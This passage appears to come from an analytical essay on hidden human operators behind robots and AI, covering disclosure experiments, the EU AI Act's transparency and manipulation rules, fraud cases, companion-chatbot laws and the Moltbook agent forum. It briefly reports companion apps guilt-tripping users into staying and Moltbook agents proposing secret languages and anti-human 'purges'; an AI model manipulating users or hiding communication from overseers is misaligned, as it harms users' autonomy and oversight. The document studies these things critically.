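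The 2023 researchers also found a statistical link between the disclosure and the loss of trust: informed children saw the robot as less humanlike. This makes sense, but seeing a robot as less humanlike doesn't always reduce trust. The children who knew about the operator in 2022 also saw the robot as less humanlike, yet they trusted it as much as the others did. Perhaps their view of it didn't change enough to affect trust.

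Closeness also fell in 2023, although it had not fallen significantly in 2020. The 2020 experiment may have been too small to detect a drop. The informed children scored 0.14 points lower on closeness, and if that was the true difference, an experiment with 144 children had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Hearing "I have no feelings" from the robot may also be more off-putting than hearing it from an adult, but comparing separate experiments can't establish that.

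A loss of trust can be appropriate. The operator can hear secrets told to the robot, so a child who learns about the remote control arguably ought to trust the robot less with them. A child who understands that an adult is listening and chooses to confide anyway would give the same trust rating as one who knows about the remote control but hasn't worked out that the operator can hear her.

### When the robot itself admits to an operator

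In *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (2022), Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues had 29 adults in Switzerland play the board game Connect 4 against a computer. A robot teammate suggested moves, and a person operated it from a booth behind the player. Just before the game, the robot told 11 people "I am being controlled by a human" and falsely told nine others "I am a fully autonomous machine". It didn't tell the remaining nine how it was controlled.

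At the end, the participants rated how autonomous or human-controlled the robot had been. Of the 11 who had heard the truth, three thought humans had controlled it, three thought it was autonomous and five were unsure. Of the nine who had heard the lie, four thought humans had controlled it and four thought it was autonomous. The announcement seems to have made very little difference.

The robot may have been the wrong source for this disclosure. In the 2020 study, van Straten and colleagues had an adult give the explanations because children would find her more credible. An adult who hears a robot say "I am being controlled by a human" might take it as a joke, or assume it means that engineers programmed the robot. Human control was also only partial in this case, since the operator controlled what the robot said but a computer program worked out which moves it should recommend.

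Nasir and colleagues also measured how often people followed the robot's suggestions over three rounds. In the second round, the robot recommended the second-best move and the player was bound to lose. The groups did not differ overall, but the paper reports two differences within single rounds as significant at p = 0.05. Compared with people who had been told nothing, those told the robot was autonomous followed it less in the second round, and those told about the operator followed it less in the third. These differences are weak evidence, because the reported test statistics correspond to p-values slightly above 0.05 and these were two of many comparisons.

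After the game, the robot asked people to prove that they were human. Those who had heard it was autonomous gave fuller answers than those who had heard about the operator (p = 0.039). The groups didn't differ significantly in how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy they found the robot.

Nasir and colleagues' sample is too small to support their suggestion that researchers may not need to hide the operator in some settings. With groups of 9 and 11, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. The loss of trust among the Dutch children in 2020 was less than half that size, so a study this small would probably have missed it.

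Even a small sample can count against a strong claim, however. If such an announcement normally convinced four in five people, the chance that three or fewer of 11 would believe it would be well under one in a thousand. The result is therefore strong evidence that this sentence, from this robot, didn't reliably inform people about who was in control.

A recent experiment also suggests that adults are hard to inform. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether demonstration videos contained remotely operated behaviour. Without any disclosure, people were right about 64.7% of the videos that did and 44.6% of those that didn't, so many apparently suspected an operator where there was none. A disclosure explaining elements of the demonstration raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points overall, and the improvement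 was 6.2 points larger for remotely operated videos than for the others. If the two kinds of video were about equally common, nearly all of the benefit came from the remotely operated ones, where accuracy would have risen to around 71%, with more than a quarter of judgements still wrong.

### Knowing about a person can make a robot seem more human

Learning that a robot has a human operator can lower people's opinion of the robot, but it can also raise it. Nasir and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tozadore and colleagues in which children rated a robot as less intelligent after learning that a person had been controlling it.

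Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, read 99 American students a short story about a robot and then showed them a three-and-a-half-minute video of it chatting with someone. The story said either that the robot had artificial intelligence and acted by itself or that a person controlled it from another room. Students who were told about the person were more likely to apply human social adjectives to the robot, both flattering (such as "friendly") and unflattering (such as "rude"). The difference was modest (a partial eta squared of 0.06), and the study found no effect of the story on a second set of adjectives.

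Crowell and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the students were describing the person behind the robot. If so, the disclosure worked, because the students attributed the friendliness to the operator, who was the only one capable of it. It also means that a questionnaire about how human a robot seems can become ambiguous once people know there is an operator, since a high score might come from someone who was fooled or from someone who understood the set-up.

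### Showing how a robot decides

Disclosure can also show people what a robot is doing when it really is autonomous. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) used a small tracked robot that roamed a pen looking for people. It switched between six built-in drives, including avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors and sleeping to save its battery. A screen displayed these drives and highlighted whichever was active.

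Forty-five people watched the robot in an online video, and 55 adults watched it live at a science centre in Bristol. About half of each group could also see the screen. They explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher marked the answers out of 6. In the online experiment, the marker didn't know who had seen the screen. The screen raised the average score from 1.9 to 3.4 online and from 1.9 to 3.5 at the science centre.

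People understood the robot much better with the screen, but they still scored only a little over half the available marks. Some with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was mapping the area or looking for certain colours. In a follow-up, *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot announce its choices aloud instead, which improved understanding by a similar amount. Spoken announcements could be useful in a care home, where a resident is unlikely to study a diagram.

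The screen also made online viewers more likely to say the robot was "thinking", which Wortham and his co-authors didn't expect. Of those who saw the screen, 65% said so, compared with 36% of those who didn't. At the science centre the figures were 56% and 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of the robot's intelligence hardly changed in either experiment. The researchers think people don't realise how many steps it takes to move around a room, and are surprised when they see them. Labels such as "Sleep" and "Detect Human" may have contributed.

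These viewers may not have been mistaken. The robot selected its own behaviour, and the screen showed it doing so. Viewers who meant this by "thinking" had understood the display. Transparency should make people's beliefs more accurate, which can mean attributing more to a robot that is more autonomous than it looks.

### When a label changes behaviour

The strongest evidence that disclosure can change what people do comes from the reverse deception, in which a program passes as a human. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. Some participants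 played against another person and some against a learning program called S++. About half of the participants received false information about whether they were playing a person or a program.

Participants cooperated slightly more with the program (46% of the time) than with people (41%). But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed they were playing against a program, whether or not this was true. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but by the second and third rounds, participants cooperated less with a supposed program than with a supposed person who had made the same choices. This gap was still there after 50 rounds.

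The researchers told another 190 players that their opponent was a program and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat it like a human. These players behaved much like those who had received only the label, so the explanation didn't remove their prejudice against the program.

This reaction differs from the one in the Amsterdam studies, where much of the children's warmth towards the robot remained after disclosure. The opponent in the game had no body, voice or shared history with the participants, and they had a reason to exploit it. The label also told them that a supposed person was a machine, whereas a notice about a hidden operator would tell people that there is a person behind a machine. That could make people more considerate or more guarded, and the game isn't evidence for either.

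Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that honesty has a drawback here and ask whether people might agree in advance to let programs pass as human in some circumstances. The case for secrecy is weaker for a robot with a hidden operator, because no comparable experiment shows that hiding the operator helps the person deceived.

### Attachment that survives the facts

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show what happens when people know the facts for months, but studies of people who already use chatbots give some idea. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that most of the Replika users it studied described emotional connections at least as strong as those they had with people. The vast majority were unsure what the chatbot was, and stopped short of treating it as a person. Some felt morally responsible for it without necessarily believing that it had human abilities. *Emotional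 Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people whose conversations with AI mattered to them emotionally, even though they knew it was artificial.

These studies show that adults who choose to use chatbots can know that a companion is artificial and still care about it. They can't show how much attachment that knowledge prevents, because they had no comparison group of users who didn't know.

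Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of 8 or 9 also feel close to television characters, animals and favourite objects. Such feelings don't have to depend on a mistake. If a resident knows that an operator picks the rooms and still enjoys the robot's visits, a notice has nothing to correct on that point. Her smile is therefore a poor test of whether a disclosure has worked. It is better to ask her who decided that the robot should visit and who can hear what she says.

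Asking is necessary because people don't reliably take in what they hear. Telling them about an operator tends to make their beliefs more accurate, as it did with the Dutch children and the viewers of the videos, but most people who heard the Connect 4 robot's announcement didn't believe it. A notice that meets a legal requirement could fail in the same way. It could also be accurate and still omit the operator, as the 14 explanations did.

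More frequent reminders might help people remember the facts, but the 2023 study suggests they could also make people feel less close to the robot. That would be a loss with little benefit for someone who enjoys the robot's company and already understands what it is.

A notice is also unlikely to help where false beliefs aren't the main problem. If residents are seeing less of their families, the care home has to keep arranging visits. If a companion app keeps people chatting when they try to say goodbye, the company has to change the app's replies.

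## What the EU AI Act and other laws require to be disclosed

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required companies that put a talking robot or an AI agent on the EU market to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. The requirement is meant mainly to stop people from mistaking a machine for a person. A nursing-home resident who is told that a robot is AI still won't know whether the robot itself, a timer or an operator started its visit.

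### Which systems need a notice

The duty falls on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market. For a robot in a nursing home, the manufacturer must build in the notice. The home is the deployer, the party that uses the system professionally. If the robot analyzes residents' faces or voices to infer their emotions, Article 50(3) separately requires the home to tell them that emotion recognition is in use.

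Article 50(1), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". The guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, divide this phrase into four tests: there must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or machines.

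The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July the European Commission approved only their content, and its covering document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The Commission's web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

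Under the EU AI Act, an AI system must have some independence from people and must infer from its input how to generate its output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems designed to work solely under full manual control. They also exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. One example is a traditional chess program, which searches through possible moves and scores the positions by a preset method. So neither the Turk, which was operated by a hidden person, nor a real chess computer of the 1980s would be an AI system.

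The required degree of independence is low, however. A system that needs a person's input qualifies if it generates output the person didn't exactly specify. Older expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded, can also qualify, so being rule-based doesn't always exclude a system.

Interaction means a two-way exchange, which can be spoken, written or physical. A single question and reply is enough. The machine may start the exchange, so a care robot that rolls up to someone and speaks first can be covered. A face-recognition door lock is not covered, because nobody can hold an exchange with it.

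The directness test excludes AI whose output reaches the audience through a person, such as a tool that helps a customer-service clerk draft replies. The last test excludes machines that communicate only with other machines.

### What the notice has to contain

Each person must receive the notice no later than their first interaction, so telling one resident doesn't cover her neighbour. Providers can use text, speech, symbols or a combination, as long as the notice is clear and stands out from its surroundings. For example, a chatbot can state that it is AI in its opening message, and a voice assistant can say so at the start of a session.

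The European Commission also says a company can't disclose this only in its terms and conditions or a manual. Nor is it enough to use a watermark that only software can read or a vague word like "assistant". A distinctive tone can support a spoken notice but can't replace it.

The notice must convey "the artificial, non-human nature" of whatever the person is interacting with. The provider doesn't have to explain who started the conversation, whether the system chose its words, or how often staff take over, so a manufacturer can comply and still leave a resident believing that her robot missed her.

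One notice before the first interaction is usually enough. In its guidelines, the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier situations, and specifically mentions AI companions, older people, children and people with disabilities. In *Show your work* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper interprets this as a demand for "calibrated trust" rather than a formality. The Commission also warns about "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message because they see it so often, and leaves the interval between reminders to the provider.

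Providers must also ensure disclosure whenever someone asks about the system's nature or "the origin of the interaction", or seems likely to be confused about its AI origin. If the resident asks "Are you a machine?", the robot has to answer truthfully. "Did somebody send you?" is also a question about the origin of the interaction in the ordinary sense. But the rest of the passage is about whether the origin is artificial, so I doubt that a regulator would read it as a duty to name the nurse who arranged the visit or the timer that triggered it.

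### AI agents and the person behind them

The guidelines require more disclosure from AI agents. An agent that books a table or negotiates a contract must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

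This comes closer to disclosing who controls the behaviour, because the other party learns that the agent acts for a person or company. It still doesn't show how much that person or company contributed. "I am an AI agent acting for Maria Rossi" would be equally accurate if Maria had dictated the message, approved a draft, or given a general instruction a month earlier and forgotten about it.

A court might not accept all of the Commission's interpretation. Article 50(1) covers systems "intended" to interact with people, but the Commission applies it to agents merely "capable" of doing so. The Stibbe lawyers Thibau Duquin and Frederiek Fernhout point out in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that this goes beyond the literal text. Article 50(1) also doesn't mention the person an agent represents, so that requirement seems to depend even more on the Commission's interpretation.

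### Obvious cases, research and fines

A provider can omit the notice if it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are interacting with AI. The provider first has to consider who is likely to meet the system, including people outside the target audience, and then what an average member of that group would notice. Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that the system is artificial, while a convincing human voice makes it less obvious.

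The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" that a person is interacting with AI. It accepts the exception for a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but rejects it for systems open to a public that includes children, older people or people with cognitive disabilities for whom this is less obvious. Most robots in nursing homes and children's wards would therefore not qualify for the exception.

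Anyone can see that a metal humanoid is a robot, but that doesn't make it obvious that AI is producing its conversation. The argument that an AI-driven robot needs no notice weakens as the public learns more about remotely operated ones. This is an inference from the Commission's test, and its guidelines don't discuss the point.

Article 50 also doesn't apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation, which a disclosure notice would ruin. Research ethics and data protection law still apply. A separate exclusion covers development work before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

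Many Wizard of Oz studies wouldn't need the research exemption, because participants are dealing with a hidden human operator. The exemption would be an uncertain defence for a team that brings a commercial robot into a care home partly to entertain the residents, because entertainment isn't research and the team may not have developed the robot for research.

A provider that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a robotics start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Anyone can complain to them, but people have no reason to complain unless they suspect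 a breach.

### A teleoperated humanoid at a fair

Suppose a company exhibits a humanoid at a trade fair, and a person in a back room controls every movement and speaks every word. The robot is under full manual control, so it isn't an AI system and Article 50(1) doesn't require a notice. The Commission states the rule about manual control, but applying it to this robot is an inference. Neither set of guidelines discusses teleoperated robots, and the July text simply lists humanoids among the AI systems that interact with people.

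Few modern humanoids are controlled so completely. Tesla's Optimus, for example, did most of its own walking. If a robot uses machine learning to keep its balance, or turns an operator's rough command into a detailed movement, it probably is an AI system. But the visitor is talking to a human being, so a sign reading "You are interacting with an AI system" would be false about the conversation, which is the part the visitor cares about, even if it accurately described how the robot walks.

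Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to label deepfakes, which include realistic AI-generated videos of objects that could plausibly exist. It could apply to a promotional film showing an AI-generated robot washing dishes, but not to genuine footage of a robot with a hidden operator, because AI didn't generate or alter the images.

### A care robot with scripted impulses

Suppose a care robot contains only a timer, a touch sensor and a set of recorded sentences. At three o'clock it says "I was just thinking about you", and when someone pats its head it says "That's nice". The Commission excludes fixed rules like these from the definition of an AI system, so the robot seems to fall outside it, though applying the exclusion to this robot is an inference.

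If the manufacturer adds a language model so that residents can talk with the product, it becomes an AI system that interacts with people. The guidelines explicitly include AI companions and humanoid robots, so a notice is required, and they indicate that older users are likely to need reminders. The Hyodol doll, which combines scripted greetings with ChatGPT, would probably count as such a system if its maker sold it in the EU.

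Oddly, this means that a robot whose initiative is entirely staged needs no notice, while one that selects some of its own remarks does. Even then, the notice doesn't distinguish the remarks the robot selects from the staged ones. A resident who hears "I'm an AI companion" in the morning and "I was just thinking about you" in the afternoon might reasonably conclude that the AI had been thinking about her.

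### A lifelike robotic pet

Under the guidelines, an AI-powered companion pet that closely resembles a real animal and imitates how pets interact with people doesn't qualify for the exception for obvious cases, so its provider must give a notice.

The Commission's guidelines don't describe a suitable notice for a robotic cat, so what follows is inference. Announcing "I am an AI system" would defeat much of the cat's purpose, and a leaflet in the box would fail the Commission's standard. A tag on the collar might work for most adults. For someone with dementia, staff may have to explain it in person more than once, although Article 50(1) puts the duty on the manufacturer.

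A simpler toy cat that purrs when someone presses a switch in its back would probably need no notice, because it only follows a fixed rule. The legal distinction depends on the technology inside, which a confused resident can't see. She could mistake the simpler cat for a living animal just as easily.

### A person posting under an AI agent's name

In the last case, a person writes a message without AI and posts it through an account that readers believe belongs to an AI agent, a recurring problem on Moltbook. Article 50(1) doesn't seem to require a notice, because the readers are interacting with a person. The rules on AI-generated text don't apply either, because no AI generated the message. Both conclusions are inferences, since the guidelines don't discuss a human posing as an AI.

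If the account really belongs to an agent that sometimes posts by itself, the agent's provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. That disclosure may stay on the profile when the owner types a post. It would then be false for that post, but Article 50(1) wouldn't require the owner to correct it.

### When software and a person take turns

Real products often mix these forms of control. Paragraph 30 of the July guidelines, clearly written with customer service in mind, warns companies not to avoid the notice merely because a person could intervene or review the AI's output. If a service mixes AI-generated and human replies, the provider must disclose the AI-generated ones, except those that people have "properly reviewed and sent" as the main parties to the conversation.

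The Stibbe lawyers writing for Lexgo add that the review has to be meaningful, so a clerk who just copies and pastes the AI's suggestions doesn't remove the need for a notice. They compare this to the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions, where a token human check doesn't count either. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since those rules are about who makes a decision, whereas Article 50(1) is about who or what a person is talking to.

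A hospital robot with three modes illustrates how this would apply. In the first, a language model talks to a child while an operator watches. The provider must give a notice, because the operator's ability to intervene doesn't remove that duty. In the second, the operator types every sentence, so none are AI-generated and no AI notice is needed. In the third, the model drafts each sentence and the operator reads, corrects and sends it.

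The exception in paragraph 30 fits the third mode badly. It makes sense for a customer-service clerk because the customer knows she is dealing with the clerk, but the child doesn't know that the operator exists. If the operator's careful review makes him the "main interlocutor", the provider has no duty to say that AI drafted the words, and Article 50(1) doesn't require it to mention the operator either. A regulator could avoid this by holding that a hidden person can't be the "main interlocutor". That seems to me the better reading, but the guidelines don't settle the question.

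For voice systems, the Commission recommends periodic reminders during longer conversations that the user is dealing with an AI, particularly when the AI's role changes. A switch from software to a human operator is plausibly such a change, so a robot could announce it. But a provider could follow the recommendation without saying that a person had taken over.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

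An AI system that gives the required notice can still be illegal for other reasons. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

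A company can break the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI without intending to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban could therefore apply to a companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving, even if nobody instructed the model to do so. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is higher than under Article 50.

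Significant harm is the difficult part to prove. The most effective farewell line that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people chatting for an extra minute or so, which is not significant harm. If similar lines led a lonely man to stop seeing his friends or to spend his savings on upgrades, the case would be much stronger, but a regulator would still have to show that the app's techniques were likely to have that effect. A doll is very unlikely to break the rule just by saying "I waited for you all day."

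The ban also covers only AI systems, so a fully teleoperated robot that deceived a resident into changing her will would be outside Article 5, just as it is outside Article 50. Ordinary fraud law would apply instead.

### Misleading buyers

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a general consumer law, prohibits businesses from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, whether by making false statements or by leaving out important information. The practice must also be likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about the product that they otherwise wouldn't. If a company targets a particularly vulnerable group, or can foresee that its practice will affect one, the practice is judged by its likely effect on an average member of that group.

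This fits faked autonomy much better than Article 50 does. A company that sells a household robot as autonomous when its staff do most of the chores by remote control misdescribes the product. Failing to mention the operators could also be unlawful, since many buyers would want to know that strangers can see into their homes. The European Commission notes that AI functionality may be an essential characteristic that a seller must disclose before a contract, even if the use of AI is obvious. It doesn't discuss hidden human labour, but the same reasoning should apply.

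The definition of a decision is fairly broad. The Commission's 2021 guidance includes a decision to continue using a service, such as scrolling further through a feed. A companion app that keeps a user in conversation by falsely claiming to need her might therefore be covered, even if she buys nothing. The claim would still have to mislead an average user, and many users may answer politely without believing it.

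The directive's main weakness is that it protects only consumers dealing with businesses. When a nursing home leases a robot, the home is the customer and may know about the operators. A resident could perhaps argue that the home misled her when it advertised the robot as part of its care. A visitor who chats with the robot for five minutes hasn't decided to buy or use anything, so consumer law gives him very little protection.

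Data protection law comes closer to requiring that the resident be told someone is listening. An organisation that collects her voice and image through the robot has to tell her who is responsible for the data, what the data are for and who receives them. It doesn't have to tell her that the person receiving them is also choosing the robot's words. Still, a privacy notice that mentioned remote operators would give her more of the relevant facts than one that mentioned only "AI".

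Carli, writing before the AI Act, was optimistic about using existing law. Courts can extend rules by analogy and apply broad principles such as good faith, and Carli proposed human dignity as a standard for judging deceptive robots. A court might well find that secretly watching a resident through her companion robot offends her dignity. But someone would first have to discover the hidden operator and bring a case, and manufacturers can learn little from a dignity standard about what to write on a label.

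### Presto and nate

In the United States, two prominent actions over human labour presented as automation have relied on the law protecting investors.

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In December 2023 Bloomberg reported that off-site workers, in places such as the Philippines, helped with more than 70% of orders. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued an order against the company. The SEC found that Presto had claimed its product eliminated human order-taking when the vast majority of orders needed human intervention. For a time, Presto had also failed to disclose that another company owned the speech technology in its product.

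Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the rules again but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and financial condition.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York brought criminal charges of securities fraud and wire fraud against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app nate. The app promised to complete purchases on any shopping site with one tap, and Saniger raised more than $40 million after telling investors that it did so with AI. Prosecutors alleged that the true automation rate was effectively zero, that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre were completing the purchases by hand, and that Saniger had told employees to keep the rate secret. The SEC filed a parallel civil complaint. These claims remain allegations unless a court has upheld them or Saniger has admitted them.

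In both cases, a precise claim about autonomy made enforcement easier. Presto claimed that its system removed the need for human order-taking, which could be checked against order records. Nate's alleged automation rate was a figure investors could request. A statement like "I felt like visiting" is much vaguer, and no investor relies on it.

Neither case had much to do with customers. Someone ordering a burger may have thought she was talking to a computer while a worker thousands of miles away listened in, but the SEC's action concerned what Presto told investors. American consumer law also prohibits deceptive practices, so a company that lied to buyers about remote operators could face action under it. As in Europe, people who encounter a product without paying for it are harder to protect than buyers.

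### Companion laws in California, New York and China

California and New York have passed laws specifically about AI companions, and both deal mainly with crisis support and reminders that the companion isn't human.

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires operators of companion chatbots to give clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

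New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, whether or not anyone would be fooled. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

New York's definition of an AI companion is also unusual because it includes asking unprompted, emotion-based questions. A system that asks "How did the interview go?" after two days of silence meets part of the definition. Legislators evidently recognised that apparent initiative helps to create a relationship. But the required notice doesn't mention that initiative, so users aren't told whether a timer prompted the question.

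New York's notice that the user is "not communicating with a human" would become false if a hidden operator took over a companion's side of the conversation. A company that used the prescribed wording unchanged could then mislead its users through the disclosure the law requires.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The rules finally adopted may differ in some details. The draft required providers to tell users that they were dealing with AI and to remind them when they first used the service, when they logged in again, or when they showed signs of dependence. After two hours of continuous use, the service had to suggest a break. The draft also prohibited services from simulating an older user's relatives, which could have applied to a doll that calls its owner "Grandma".

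It went further than the two American laws by requiring a person to take over the conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm. That is a good reason to have a human operator, but someone in such danger may need to know that a person is now there, since a reminder an hour earlier that they were talking to an AI would no longer be true.

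## How staged agency distorts judgements about AI minds

Faked autonomy can also mislead people who never interact with the machine. A screenshot of an AI agent announcing that it is conscious can reach millions of readers within a day, who can't tell whether a person told the agent to write it. The biggest case so far is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where for about a week in early 2026 even some experts thought they might be watching AI systems organise themselves.

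### Moltbook's first week

Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with help from his own bot and launched it in late January. Much like Reddit users, agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, while people are only meant to watch. The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks from its owner's computer. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the site claimed 1.5 million agents five days after Schlicht started work.

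Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* reported that agents claimed they were becoming conscious, invented secret languages, preached a new religion and planned a "total purge" of humanity. The religion, Crustafarianism, was about lobsters and moulting. An agent also complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and others proposed a private, agents-only language.

Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point when computers become more intelligent than people. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, said it was the most incredible "sci-fi take-off-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Karpathy knows very well how language models work, but even he couldn't tell from a post who had prompted it. He later called the site a "dumpster fire", according to the Associated Press (2026).

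By then, doubts about Moltbook had grown. Li recounts that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and about 17,000 human accounts behind its 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media reported that the flaw let people post as any agent. Moltbook's creators fixed it quickly once Wiz told them, according to Fortune (2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. *MIT Technology Review* called Moltbook "AI theatre", and NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots* repeated that verdict.

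NDTV also told readers that people had written the most dramatic posts, but most of this evidence doesn't show that. The open database shows that people could have posted as agents, but not how often they did. The 17,000 accounts averaged 88 agents each, which suggests scripts and mass registration more than human authors, because nobody can type posts for 88 agents all day. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports an extreme example of one X account linked to 2,328 agents. Stewart's tracing is the best evidence that particular famous posts were fake, but it covers only a few of them.

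### Li's timing measure

Li tried to tell from the timing of posts which agents people were prompting. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a timer called a heartbeat, which Li puts at every four hours or more. The agent reads the site, may post or comment, and goes dormant again. A prompt from the owner between heartbeats breaks that rhythm, so Li treats regular posting as a sign of autonomy.

Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap. Suppose an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours, and the gaps differ from it by 0, 0, 1 and −1. The squared differences average 0.5, so the standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71 hours. Dividing by 4 gives a score of about 0.18.

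If a second agent's gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 1 and 14.5 hours, the mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 6.1, so the score is about 1.5. Both agents posted five times in 16 hours. Li would count the first as autonomous, because it scores below 0.5, and the second as human-influenced, because it scores above 1.0. Li treats scores in between as ambiguous.

Li applied this to 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks. Of the accounts that had posted often enough to classify, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.0. Li then searched for the first appearance of six viral phenomena and compared how common each was before and after a shutdown of the site in early February.

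| Phenomenon | Timing of the first account to post it | Fall in prevalence after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness claims | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
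| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six traced to a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify only four of the six first posters. Since only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous ones. The fall in prevalence doesn't show that humans prompted the posts either. Talk of "my human" fell more steeply than talk of consciousness, yet Li attributes the "my human" talk to Moltbook's instruction file, which included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with.

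Li also relies on style, and thought the first post about consciousness suggested careful human composition because it compared error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. But by 2026 any good language model could write such a post in seconds.

AI agents can start discussing consciousness without a person raising the subject. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that when two copies of its model Claude talked freely to each other, the conversation nearly always turned to consciousness. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that identity and consciousness formed by far the largest group of topics even in Moltbook's discussions of science. The site's instructions also suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent. So a person may well have written the first post about consciousness, while models wrote many of the thousands that followed without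 anyone asking for that topic.

### Testing the measure

The measure leaves out most of the site's agents, because only 9,838 of the 55,932 had posted at least five times, the minimum Li required. The 15.3% is therefore 1,510 agents, less than 3% of the total.

Many of those had short records, where chance has a large effect. A purely random timer, like the care robot's random glances, produces gaps whose standard deviation equals their mean, so it scores about 1 in the long run, on the border of "human-influenced". But over only five posts, it has about a 20% chance of scoring below 0.5 (or 13% if the standard deviation is calculated with the usual small-sample correction). An owner who prompted an agent at five random moments could therefore make it look autonomous by chance.

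The measure also penalises agents for being selective. If an agent decides independently at each waking whether to post, and does so with probability p, its score approaches √(1 − p). To stay below 0.5, it has to post on more than three quarters of its wakings. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the default heartbeat as 30 minutes rather than four hours. With that timer, an agent that posted ten times a day would score about 0.89. An agent that often decides it has nothing to add is arguably showing more autonomy than one that posts every time it wakes, but it scores worse.

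Posts written by humans can also appear at regular intervals. An owner could write ten posts on a Sunday and have a script release one every four hours, which would give a score near zero. Li acknowledges this possibility but thinks it would leave operators with too little flexibility.

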